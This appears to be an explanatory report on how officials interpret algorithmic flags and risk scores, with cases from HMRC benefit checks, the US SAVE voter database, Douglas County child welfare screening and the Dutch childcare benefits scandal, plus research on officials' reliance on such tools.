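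The payroll check would have spared only some of them. Even the lenient version cleared only 5,327 people, just over a third of those who turned out to be eligible. The others suffered mainly because HMRC suspended payments before asking any questions, as it had in the pilot with far fewer families.

### Which skills were missing

The temporary staff could not yet read a payroll record well enough to judge where someone lived. This gap in their training was fairly small, and HMRC could have taught them a simplified version of the check in August. It did so in October, and had used the simplified check to restore 5,327 payments by mid-November.

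The analysts checked how many claimants matched, and that number had not changed. But a stable total is weak evidence that a dataset still records the same thing as before, so they needed a habit of checking the dates of the absences, which would have shown that some were years old.

The most serious gap was among managers. HMRC already knew the travel data were unreliable on their own and had designed the payroll check partly for that reason. Yet no senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and an internal audit found that nobody had formally assessed the risk of moving the check. Workshop participants treated a staffing problem as a reason to change the order of the work. Someone with authority over the exercise should have asked how many families the check had protected in the pilot, and what would happen to similar families without it.

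The cross-government board that had approved the data exchange had no remit over how HMRC handled the matches afterwards. HMRC did not tell the board about the changes, and saw no need to. The board has since told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a full rollout.

### The repair and the second rollout

HMRC made its main corrections within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. It restored the payroll check, accepted telephone confirmation, apologised, gave claimants four more weeks to reply and offered compensation for proven loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people. It handled more than 22,500 calls about the exercise but cannot say how long families waited on average for payments to resume.

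The exercise also found thousands of people receiving money they were not entitled to. HMRC estimates savings of £60 million from the first rollout, against the £128 million it had expected for the year. Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, said HMRC was right to look for new ways to tackle fraud and error and should not let the missteps discourage it.

When HMRC resumed the checks in March 2026, staff checked the payroll first, and claimants had a month to answer before they lost any money. The match now includes ferries and Channel Tunnel trains. HMRC also removes from it Northern Ireland families who travelled to Ireland, and claims for children born after the absence. HMRC had good reason to treat Northern Ireland separately. Marks reports that 744 of the 826 claimants flagged there in the first rollout were eligible, so the flag was wrong nine times in ten. HMRC began with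 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every case.

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claimants ineligible. Marks compares this with the 39% found ineligible in the first rollout. The comparison favours the new process, because staff now remove employed claimants before opening an enquiry. Excluding the people cleared by payroll data, the first rollout's rate was also about half. The new process spares many families an enquiry, but these figures do not yet show that it is better at choosing among those who remain. The rate may still rise, because eligible families' cases closed first in the first rollout.

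Marks now expects the savings to fall short of the £350 million that the government forecast in 2024. To make up some of the shortfall, HMRC proposes to search a longer period for absences, this time deliberately and with a rule that excludes absences that ended before the claim began.

### Flagged voters in the United States

American states have had a similar experience with a federal database called Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements, or SAVE. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs it. Officials once used SAVE mostly to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. In 2025 the department added Social Security data and let states search entire voter rolls for noncitizens.

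SAVE first checks the citizenship status in a person's Social Security record and searches other databases if that record shows a noncitizen, according to emails obtained by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. Immigrants often get a Social Security number well before they become citizens, and the record may never be updated.

In October 2025 Texas announced that a search of more than 18 million voters had flagged 2,724 people as potential noncitizens. The state sent the names to county officials to investigate. It did not first consult its own Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences and keeps copies of the passports and other papers applicants show. A spokesperson said the secretary of state's office was not an investigative agency. Several county officials said they had not thought of asking the department either.

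Those who did look at another source soon found citizens on their lists, and so did officials in Missouri.

| County | Voters flagged | Result of further checks |
|---|---|---|
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 33 still on the list after federal and state revisions |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 133 still on the list after the same revisions |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 proved citizenship; 14 had stated on their forms that they were not citizens |
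| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 were citizens |
| Potter, Texas | 9 | 3 had proof of citizenship on file with the state |

Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, could tell from her own files that something was wrong with the list of voters SAVE had flagged as non-citizens. The second person on it had registered at his naturalisation ceremony, and his form bore the initials of the employee who had helped him. In Denton County, the paper forms showed that election workers had registered fourteen people who had truthfully answered that they were not citizens. SAVE was right about those voters, and a clerk who dismissed the whole list as unreliable would have left them on the roll.

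Reports differ on how many of the 97 flagged voters in Travis County, Texas, had proved their citizenship to the Department of Public Safety. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported 11, while The Washington Times (2026) cited a county filing that gave the number as 65. The two counts may include different things. The department also issues licences to lawful immigrants, so a voter can have documents on file there without having proved citizenship.

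In May 2026, more than six months after announcing the flags, Texas asked the department to check all 2,724 names. The check took about six weeks. By then counties had cancelled the registrations of people who had not answered a letter within 30 days, and The Texas Tribune reported in July that nobody knew exactly how many of them were citizens. The state told counties to reinstate voters whose citizenship the records confirmed.

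In its final tally in September, Texas announced that 578 of the 2,724, or 21%, had shown they were citizens (quoted in Raw Story, *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters*, 2026). For 506 of them, the proof was passport information that the federal government added to SAVE after Texas had run its search. The state referred 117 people for investigation (Contreras, *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting*, 2026). About 2,000 were in neither group. They may be noncitizens who registered by mistake or citizens who never replied, and the totals do not separate the two.

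The Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report* gives the federal count of noncitizens on the state's rolls in June 2026 as 2,549. *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (Groves, 2026) reports that state officials compared the federal list with their own file and found that most of these people had applied to register but were still "pending". The federal count may have been right about their citizenship, but most of them were not registered voters.

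The federal agency USCIS has defended SAVE, saying it "is doing exactly what it is supposed to do", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025). Brian Broderick, who leads the division responsible, acknowledged to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that SAVE cannot always find the latest status of people born abroad. He said it was up to states to decide what to do when SAVE could not verify someone. Missouri had told its counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting before anyone had confirmed the flags. When reporters asked Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, whether that was a problem, he said it was a "good point".

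USCIS also reported to Congress that SAVE was 98% accurate in 2025, down from 99% the year before. That figure can't be compared with the 21% in Texas, because it measures how often employees reached the right result when they checked a case by hand, while the Texas figure is a share of the people flagged. Christina Adkins, the Texas elections director, told counties that SAVE had some inaccurate information but that most of it matched the state's licence records.

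A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026. In September, the Supreme Court allowed its use for now, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court lets Trump use revamped voter eligibility database* (2026). Local officials can therefore expect more lists.

### When both sources are out of date

The agreement that reassured Adkins is weaker evidence than it appears, because two records can contain the same error. In April 2026 Jane Nelson, then Texas secretary of state, warned USCIS in a letter quoted by PolitiFact that some state licence records gave the wrong citizenship status. A licence file and a Social Security file can both hold a person's status from years ago, so both may still list someone as a noncitizen after they have naturalised.

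Ana, an invented voter, got her Social Security number in 2012 and her licence in 2016, became a citizen in 2019 and has never applied for a passport. Two agencies still list her as a noncitizen, but both records date from before 2019, so their agreement doesn't confirm her current status. A passport would show that she is a citizen, because only citizens can get one, but the lack of one proves no more than a missing payslip did in Britain.

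The Department of Homeland Security already holds Ana's naturalisation file, which would settle whether she is a citizen. Searching for it requires an immigration number that voter registration forms do not ask for and that SAVE cannot always find. Until that changes, a county official has to ask Ana whether she is a citizen, and cannot infer the answer if she does not reply to a letter.

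## What a risk score means and what an official must know to read it

A risk score usually concerns something that nobody knows yet, such as whether a child will come to harm next year. A county official cannot look up the answer in a file, as they could when checking whether someone is a citizen. Even when every record behind the score is correct, the official can still misunderstand what the score means.

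Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, Colorado, is a good place to study this problem because the developers of its risk score published how it works and other researchers recorded the staff who used it. The county receives reports, called referrals, from teachers, police officers, relatives and others who suspect that someone is abusing or neglecting a child. A team of caseworkers, with at least one supervisor, usually meets the next morning to decide which referrals to investigate. In February 2019 the county introduced a model that gives each referral a score from 1 to 20.

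### Eight questions to ask about a score

An official who understands a score can answer the questions below. For Douglas County, most of the answers come from the developers, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*. The percentages come from Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

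| Question | Answer in Douglas County |
|---|---|
| What outcome does it predict? | That the authorities will remove the child from home, if the county investigates |
| Over what period? | The two years after the referral |
| From which records? | State records on child welfare and public benefits |
| For which population? | Children in referrals from the Denver area and Larimer County in 2015 and 2016 |
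| What does each value mean as a probability? | Less than 5% for scores below 9; 35% for a score of 20 |
| Who set the threshold? | Nobody set one for investigating; each team decides |
| How often is it wrong, and for whom? | About 65 in 100 children with the top score are not removed; removal rates at each score are similar across racial groups |
| What does it leave out? | What the caller said had happened |

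The county cares about harm, but the score predicts removal as a proxy because every removal is recorded and much harm is not. Removal also depends on what the authorities notice and decide. A family may have a high chance of losing a child partly because social workers already watch it closely, while a child whom no outsider sees can suffer for years with a low score.

Vaithianathan and colleagues tested the proxy by looking for severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents more than 60 days after a referral. In about 27% of these cases, the child had earlier scored 19 or 20, the top tenth of the scale. If scores were unrelated to severe harm, the figure would have been roughly 10%. The comparison somewhat overstates the score's accuracy, because the developers used each child's highest earlier score, and children with more referrals have more chances of a high one. Even so, in nearly three-quarters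 of the cases the child had never scored 19 or higher, so a low or middling score is poor evidence that a child is safe.

Whether the score works equally well for different groups depends on the outcome. Black and non-Black children with the same score had similar removal rates. Overall, children who had scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as other children to die or nearly die in the follow-up period, but among Black children the ratio was only 1.4. The numbers were small, and the 95% confidence interval for Black children ran from 0.5 to 3.9, so the data are consistent with either no relationship or one as strong as the overall figure. The developers advised the county to tell its screeners about the difference.

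The 20 values are ranks. The developers divided children in greater Denver into 20 equal groups by predicted risk, so a score of 20 marks the highest 5% there and does not mean twice the risk of a 10. Low scores are more common in Douglas County, whose families are typically at lower risk. The model scores every child named on a referral, including siblings, and the referral takes the highest score, which may not belong to the child the caller was worried about.

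Staff learned in training, almost correctly, that the score reflected nothing about the current allegation. Of the model's 460 inputs, 26 describe the referral itself, such as the number of alleged victims, but none describes what the caller said had happened. The rest depend on finding each person's history. The county originally required an exact match on name, Social Security number and date of birth, so if the caller did not know a father's date of birth, the model could miss his whole record and the score could be too low. The county later added rules to improve the matching.

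### How often a flag is right

Many offices set a threshold, flag every case that scores above it, and check those cases. An official who receives a flag needs to know the system's positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are correctly flagged. Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong, and its system flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones.

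| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Right claims | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flags are correct, or 14%. The general formula, where *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of wrong claims that the system flags and *p* the share of right claims that it passes, is:

Positive predictive value = (*b* × *s*) ÷ [(*b* × *s*) + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)]

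Here that gives 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098) = 14%.

An official who hears that the system catches 80% of wrong claims may conclude that a flagged claim is 80% likely to be wrong. This overlooks how many claims are correct. If 200 of 10,000 claims are wrong, and the system flags 80% of those and 10% of the correct ones, it flags 160 wrong claims and 980 correct ones. A flagged claim is then only about 14% likely to be wrong.

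The flag is still useful. A flagged claim has a 14% chance of being wrong, compared with 2% for all claims and less than 0.5% for those that pass. That is a good reason to telephone the claimant, but it doesn't justify stopping the payments before the call.

If the same system moved to an office where 20% of claims were wrong, it would flag 1,600 claims correctly and 800 falsely, so 67% of its flags would be right. Testing the system on claims that staff already doubted would therefore make it look much better than it would be in everyday work.

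The threshold matters just as much. Suppose a manager raises it, so that the system flags only half of the 200 wrong claims but passes 98% of the right ones. It now produces 100 correct flags and 196 false ones, so 34% of flags are correct. Staff waste less time and trouble fewer honest people, but they miss 100 wrong claims instead of 40. The "high risk" label may look the same on screen before and after the change.

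Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these figures. The original system classified 8,980 of the 10,000 claims correctly, so a supplier could truthfully call it 90% accurate, but a system that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate.

### Why a calibrated score can mislead about one person

A risk score is calibrated if predicted and observed rates agree. In Douglas County, the authorities would then remove from home about 35 of every 100 children whose score indicates a 35% risk of removal. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe their score as well calibrated across race, age and gender, based on data from the whole Denver area. An official in Douglas County would want to see the same test on the county's own children.

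A calibrated score is right on average for people who look alike in the records, but those people may differ in ways the records do not show. Suppose 100 children each have a predicted 35% risk of being removed from home. In 50 of the families, a violent parent has just moved out for good, and the true risk is 10%. In the other 50, the parent is still there, and the risk is 60%. On average, 5 children from the first group and 30 from the second will be removed, so the score is calibrated even though 35% is wrong for every family. A caseworker who learns by telephone whether the parent has left for good has good reason to depart from the score.

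That reasoning is easy to abuse. Almost every family has something in its favour, and a caseworker who lowers the risk for all 100 for that reason will underestimate the group's risk, because the 35 removals will still happen. The new information must distinguish this family from the others with the same score.

A calibrated score can also be useless. In the benefits office, a system that gave every claim a 2% risk would be perfectly calibrated but would not help staff decide which claims to check.

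Calibration can fail later as records and policies change. The Douglas County developers set up alerts for when the average of any input drifts from its earlier level, but they point out that some serious errors barely move the average. If about half the people in the records are men and somebody accidentally swaps the codes for men and women, no alert appears, although the predictions become much worse. HMRC's analysts similarly missed a change because the number of travel matches stayed steady.

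### What caseworkers in Douglas County did with the score

The county gave its screening staff three hours of training before the score came into use. Trainers briefly explained how the model worked and how well it predicted, and spent much of the time on policy, including the rule that no score would require a team to investigate or close a referral.

Eiermann and colleagues obtained usable videos of 41 team meetings, covering 207 referrals, from soon after the launch. The county was then running a randomized trial in which only some teams saw the score. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each referral. They read the family's history, then the new report, and discussed the case. Teams with access to the score looked it up only after reaching a first decision. The county had chosen this order partly because it worried that a team that saw a high score first would investigate without further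 thought.

The screen showed the score on a dial and the predicted rate of removal on a chart. Staff discussed the score but never the predicted rate. They paid most attention to very high and very low scores and dismissed those in the middle. One team that could not decide on a complicated referral looked up the score, found an 8 and thought it was about as inconclusive as their own judgment. A caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant.

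Many did not know what went into the score either, and some admitted they had not read the training materials. The model did not use parents' criminal records, but several assumed it did, perhaps because the teams read court records themselves. One caseworker, for example, said a score was "probably low" because the only history was a drink-driving charge.

When the score agreed with the team's decision, staff noted this and went on to the next referral. The researchers found no instance of anyone questioning such a score. When it disagreed, staff discussed it at length, but mostly to work out what was wrong with it. They suspected that it gave too much weight to old reports or to alcohol, or that it missed something they knew, for example that the family was already seeing a social worker.

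The researchers then used a logistic regression to test whether scores and decisions were related. This method estimates how the odds of an investigation change with each extra point in the score. Each extra point was associated with roughly 2% lower odds (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), a difference well within what chance would produce.

Eiermann and colleagues take this to confirm that scores seldom changed anyone's mind, but the regression is weak evidence for that. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06 per point. Over the 19 points between the lowest and highest scores, the odds of investigation could fall to one-sixth or triple, so the regression could have missed a fairly strong relationship. It also cannot show what a team would have decided without the score.

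The transcripts are better evidence because they record what people said after they saw the score. The researchers found only two decisions that changed, both after a high score. In the first, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker brought up the child's cuts again, which might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out abuse. In the second, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another referral open. A score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable with closing it, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed combining the two.

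The study covers one county, where staff had only just begun to use the tool and knew that researchers were watching. The researchers could not follow individuals from one meeting to the next, so they cannot say whether a few people made most of the remarks or anyone's understanding improved. They also did not follow the children, so the study does not show which decisions were right. The county has since changed both the tool and the way teams meet.

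### Did the staff misread it?

The team with the 8 clearly treated a fairly definite prediction as no prediction at all. At the time, any score below 9 meant less than a 5% chance of removal, though an 8 looks neutral on a scale from 1 to 20. The 12 was slightly above the middle for greater Denver, and Douglas County families tend to score lower than that, so it was not neutral either.

The staff had good reason for much of the rest. They had to decide whether a particular report justified an investigation, and the score was calculated without any information about what the report alleged. One team wanted to investigate because a child had been hurt in an altercation with the mother. A caseworker guessed that the score would have been 1 without the family's long history. Even if the guess was right, a score of 1 would not have been a reason to ignore the injury.

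The developers' figures on earlier practice support both sides. Before the county had the tool, it investigated 46% of the children who would have scored 1, and the authorities later removed only 0.3% of those investigated. Vaithianathan and colleagues call that investigation rate excessive. Some of the visits were probably unnecessary, but a report of a burn deserves a visit whatever the family's past, and a visit can protect a child without leading to a removal. The figures for children who would have scored 20 are harder for the staff to answer. The county had declined to investigate more than 40% of them, and 27% of those it didn't investigate were referred again and removed within two years. Teams that judged mainly by the allegation were missing something in the family's history.

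A score that leaves out the allegation can still be a starting point. Suppose 1,000 children have a score that means a 4% risk, so 40 will be removed, and callers report a certain injury for half of those 40 and a tenth of the others. The injury is then reported for 20 children who will be removed and 96 who won't, so a child with that report has a risk of 20 ÷ 116, or 17%. If the score means 35%, the same report raises the risk to 175 ÷ 240, or 73%. A team that ignores either the score or the injury loses useful information. But the teams were given no figures like these and had no threshold, so they had to work out for themselves what a number from 1 to 20 meant for a yes-or-no decision.

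Staff objected that the score omits the new allegation when they disliked a score, but forgot this objection when the score supported them. The omission does not excuse questioning only the scores that disagreed, because it also limits the scores that agreed. A team that closes a referral and then sees a score of 2 has learned something about the family's past, but nothing about whether the new report is true.

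Better training on the percentages would have corrected the misreading of the score of 8. The team would still have had to decide whether to investigate, because a correct estimate of the chance of removal does not determine how serious a report must be to warrant a visit.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Staff in Douglas County had heard what kinds of records the score was based on, but Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims could not see why a computer had selected a particular claim.

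The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2011 the government took an increasingly hard line on fraud, and the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros at once. A parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented in December 2020, and the Cabinet resigned the next month.

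One of the authority's tools, a risk classification model, was in use from April 2013 to November 2019, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The fullest description of the model's scores is in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator. The model compared each application with earlier correct and incorrect ones, using several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. It gave each application a score from 0 to 1, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. They could not see which indicators had produced a score.

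Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports the same thing, but it relies on the regulator's report, so it is not independent confirmation. The regulator's own evidence is strong, because the tax authority admitted in writing that the employee handling a case did not know why the system had selected it.

Knowing what the score predicted would have helped these officials. The model estimated the risk that an application was incorrect, whether through fraud or an honest mistake, so a high score did not justify calling a parent a fraudster. The director of the benefits office told the regulator that the aim was to catch errors early and spare parents large repayments later. Amnesty International nevertheless regards the model as fraud monitoring, because in policy documents from 2016 the tax authority treated such supervision as a way to find both errors and fraud early. It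 also reports that officials who reviewed a high-scoring application could label the parent a fraudster however small the error.

The threshold for staff review was also unclear. One employee told the regulator that the 100 highest-scoring applications went to staff. The benefits office had told the National Ombudsman that staff in principle checked every application above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below it. Under either rule, an application could reach an official because the others that month had scored lower.

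One of the hidden indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to the director, lacking Dutch citizenship raised the risk score, but not enough by itself to make it high. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found documents showing its use from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority dropped it because it no longer helped to predict errors. Foreign parents' right to the benefit depends on whether they live in the Netherlands lawfully, and the model had no indicator for that. An official who had seen citizenship among the reasons for a score could have checked the parent's right of residence and disregarded citizenship.

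The regulator found that using nationality in the model was unnecessary and discriminatory. According to Computable, the regulator later imposed a fine of €2.75 million, which also covered records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that the tax authority should have deleted in 2014. The model did not use second nationalities.

A high score could delay a parent's payment and lead to a request for documents. Parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. An official who did not know why the model had chosen a case could not have explained the choice, but could still have told the parent which document was missing. Amnesty International says the authority consistently refused to clarify its decisions, so the model's hidden indicators only partly explain why parents got no answer.

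The authority could reclaim everything a parent had received if one signature was missing from a childcare contract. With a rule this strict, an official who checks a file line by line will often find a fault, and the score will seem right. The authority regularly added new examples of correct and incorrect applications to the model. If some came from these checks, minor faults found in one group of parents would have raised the scores of similar parents later.

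Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal, and the regulator's findings support this. Staff also selected people by nationality without the model, in one case ignoring the base rate. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, of whom at most 2.5% had been part of the alert.

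In that episode, seeing the indicators might not have led officials to protect parents. An official who already believed that foreigners were more likely to cheat might have taken "not Dutch" as a sound reason for suspicion. Explanations shown with scores help only if the official can recognise when an explanation is bad.

Members of parliament have also had trouble getting explanations. In January 2025, two were still asking for a reconstruction of how the model came about and why officials had chosen its indicators, according to a letter from the finance ministry's benefits directorate (DG Toeslagen, 2025).

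## When officials follow a recommendation and when they set it aside

The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims knew only that a computer had selected a case. Many other officials see a score or a suggested action alongside a file that may contradict it, and have to decide how much weight to give the recommendation. Researchers call this reliance and measure it in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same office.

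### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the official's decision matches the recommendation. The override rate is the share in which they differ. Any office that stores both decisions and recommendations can calculate these rates.

A second measure compares the decisions officials make with a recommendation to those they make without one. It requires a comparison group, such as teams that cannot see the score.

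For numerical estimates, researchers can calculate the weight on advice. The official makes an estimate, sees the recommendation and then makes a final estimate:

Weight on advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose a caseworker puts the chance that a claim is wrong at 30%, the system puts it at 70%, and the caseworker then settles on 40%. The weight is (40 − 30) ÷ (70 − 30) = 0.25, so the caseworker moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it. The formula would divide by zero if the advice equalled the first estimate, so it leaves out cases in which a recommendation only makes someone surer.

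A high agreement rate doesn't necessarily show that officials follow a tool blindly, because they might have made most of the same choices without it. Suppose a tool recommends paying or checking each of 1,000 claims. Officials working alone would make the same choice as the tool on 940 of them, and once they see its recommendations they agree on 955. The agreement rate is 95.5%, but the tool changed only about 15 decisions, a quarter of the 60 on which officials would have differed from it.

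Even those 15 changes do not prove automation bias, because the tool may have been right. If it was right in 12 of them, only the other three could show automation bias, and someone would have to read those files to see whether they held evidence against the recommendation. A low agreement rate does not rule out automation bias either, because staff who reject 300 of 1,000 recommendations may still accept most of the wrong ones.

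### Override rates in Poland and Spain

Override rates in several European systems are very low. In 2019, the last year of Poland's profiling of unemployed people, the research organisation AlgorithmWatch reported that labour office staff questioned fewer than one in 100 profiles. Staff said they had little time, feared trouble with supervisors and believed the process was objective. These reasons are better evidence of undue reliance than the low rate.

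Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has abused a partner will do so again. In a 2022 audit, the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the computed risk level in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the 95% includes any cases in which an officer thought the risk was overstated. The figure is for the first version of the system. Spain introduced a second version in January 2025.

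Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate risks such as violent reoffending, and were still using it when Eticas published an audit in 2024. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the result in 3.2% of cases. In both Spanish systems, staff answer the questions that produce the risk level, so the recommendation already contains some of their own judgement. Agreement would therefore be high even if they thought carefully about every case.

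### Three Dutch experiments

In an experiment reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked participants to act as board members of a Dutch high school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that an algorithm had produced the scores and told the rest that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

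The three teachers scored 4, 6 and 8, but the teacher with the 4 never had the worst written evaluation. Dismissing that teacher counted as following the score. The first two studies used ordinary citizens, who can serve on Dutch school boards, and the third used civil servants.

| Study | Participants | Followed the score from an algorithm | Followed the score from human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
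| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by asking whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. They found no such tendency in any of their three studies. The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance, and civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the experts (p = 0.006). In every group, more than three-quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

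Participants made one hypothetical decision, with no backlog and no supervisor, using a score they had never seen before, so these results do not show that officials resist computers in their daily work. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that automation bias is well documented in aviation and healthcare, where people routinely use reliable systems, and that civil servants may defer more to algorithms as they gain experience with them.

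The design also doesn't show who was right. A score that is 95% accurate may be better evidence than a few sentences from a colleague, so some participants who overrode it may have relied on it too little. Some who appeared to follow it may have been careless. In the first study, 11.2% of the algorithm group dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation, and only slightly more followed the score.

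### The teacher with a Moroccan name

The second and third studies also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a common Moroccan surname, El Amrani, while for others all three teachers had Dutch surnames. Among 792 citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one.

That difference is consistent with selective adherence, but the evidence is weak. The p-value is 0.083 on the usual two-sided test and 0.042 on a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the expected direction. The gap was also larger when participants thought the scores came from human experts (12.9% against 6.2%) than when they thought an algorithm had produced them (11.6% against 10.6%). This contrast could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the fear that an algorithm makes people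 more willing to act on a prejudice.

Among 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent, the pattern reversed. They dismissed the low-scoring teacher 5.0% of the time when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had a Dutch one (p = 0.020). The survey took place weeks after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and the dangers of algorithms. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. The 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms were not significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the experts (6.9% against 8.8%).

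The comparison with those 498 citizens concerns distrust of algorithms, so it does not explain how civil servants treated the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Nobody had given civil servants the same task before the scandal, and the civil servants studied differed from the citizens in other ways. For example, their average age was 55 and most were men.

Participants may also have chosen the answer that made them look fair. They were invited through a survey panel linked to the government, at a time when discrimination was in the news. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc accept that this is possible but find a real change in attitudes more plausible. The data fit both explanations, and they don't show how the same people would decide under a heavy workload.

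### Advice that confirms what an official thinks

Selective adherence can occur without a stereotype. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just Like I Thought'*, showed 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed a recommendation more when it matched their professional intuition. This habit protects the public from bad recommendations when the officers' intuition is sound, but it also makes officers whose intuition is wrong less likely to follow a good recommendation that would correct them.

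The Douglas County teams behaved in much the same way, questioning scores only when they disagreed with them. Kentucky judges have had to consider risk scores before trial since 2011. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the state's courts, which found that judges overrode low scores more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

Interviews suggest that officials seldom leave a decision entirely to an algorithm. Snow (2021), in *From Satisficing to Artificing*, asked frontline staff how they used algorithmic tools. Most said they combined the output with their own judgement, some said they ignored it, and few said they deferred to it. These answers are evidence of how staff see their work, but they may understate deference, because few people would tell an interviewer that they let a computer decide.

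### Morning and afternoon sessions

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines what officials did with real cases in a large county in the western United States. In December 2021 the county began scoring reports of child abuse and neglect from 1 to 20. Because of a technical limit in the county's case management system, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones.

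Each team of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers has an hour for up to four reports. The team can close a report, send it for a formal investigation or choose a less intrusive family assessment. The data cover October 2020 to September 2023 and contain about 130,000 records, one for each child on each report.

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score had modest effects. Teams with the score took up fewer low-risk reports and more often chose the less intrusive assessment for those they did take up. The researchers found no matching effect on high-risk reports.

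There is good reason to doubt these estimates, because morning and afternoon teams may have differed before the score was introduced. A difference-in-differences calculation would account for this by subtracting the change in afternoon decisions from the change in morning decisions. The researchers describe this calculation in the paper's methods section, but report in the limitations section that they could not do it because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning sessions from afternoon ones in the period before the score.

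After the launch, morning teams took up 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same for both. This 11-point gap is in the opposite direction from the reported effect, and nobody can tell how much of it existed before the launch.

The results also depend on how cases are compared. When Haim and Vaithianathan compare cases by whether the team could see the score, their fullest model puts the rate for very low-risk reports 3.7 points lower when the score was visible, a difference that could be due to chance. For high-risk reports, the rate is 4.8 points higher, which does not fit the conclusion that the score affected only low-risk reports. When they compare cases by whether the team used the score, the rate for low-risk reports is about 9 points lower. But supervisors chose when to use it, and may have done so in unusual cases.

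### The colour on the screen

The county's screen also showed one of five risk categories, from very low (green) to very high (red). The county did not tell teams what to do at each colour, but a caseworker could easily read red as an instruction to investigate.

To test this, Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just below and just above each boundary between categories, a method called regression discontinuity. Two families with almost equal predicted risks can fall on opposite sides of a boundary, so one appears in orange and the other in red. If teams treat them very differently, the category or colour is the likely reason.

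Teams took up more reports just above the boundary between orange and red, and sent more of them for formal investigation. Most other boundaries made no difference. But reports that had just crossed from very low to low risk were less likely to go forward, the opposite of what a higher risk rating should cause. The researchers tested four boundaries and two kinds of decision, so chance could produce one or two odd results. The effect of red is plausible but needs to be confirmed in other settings.

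### Effects that fade

Haim and Vaithianathan report that the score's effects were strongest in the early months and then weakened, even though teams looked it up more often. Staff may have learned from the score and begun to apply those lessons to every case. They may also have kept looking at it out of habit while giving it less weight, or the predictions may have become less accurate after the pandemic. The data do not show which explanation is right, but they show why how often staff open a tool is a poor measure of how much they rely on it.

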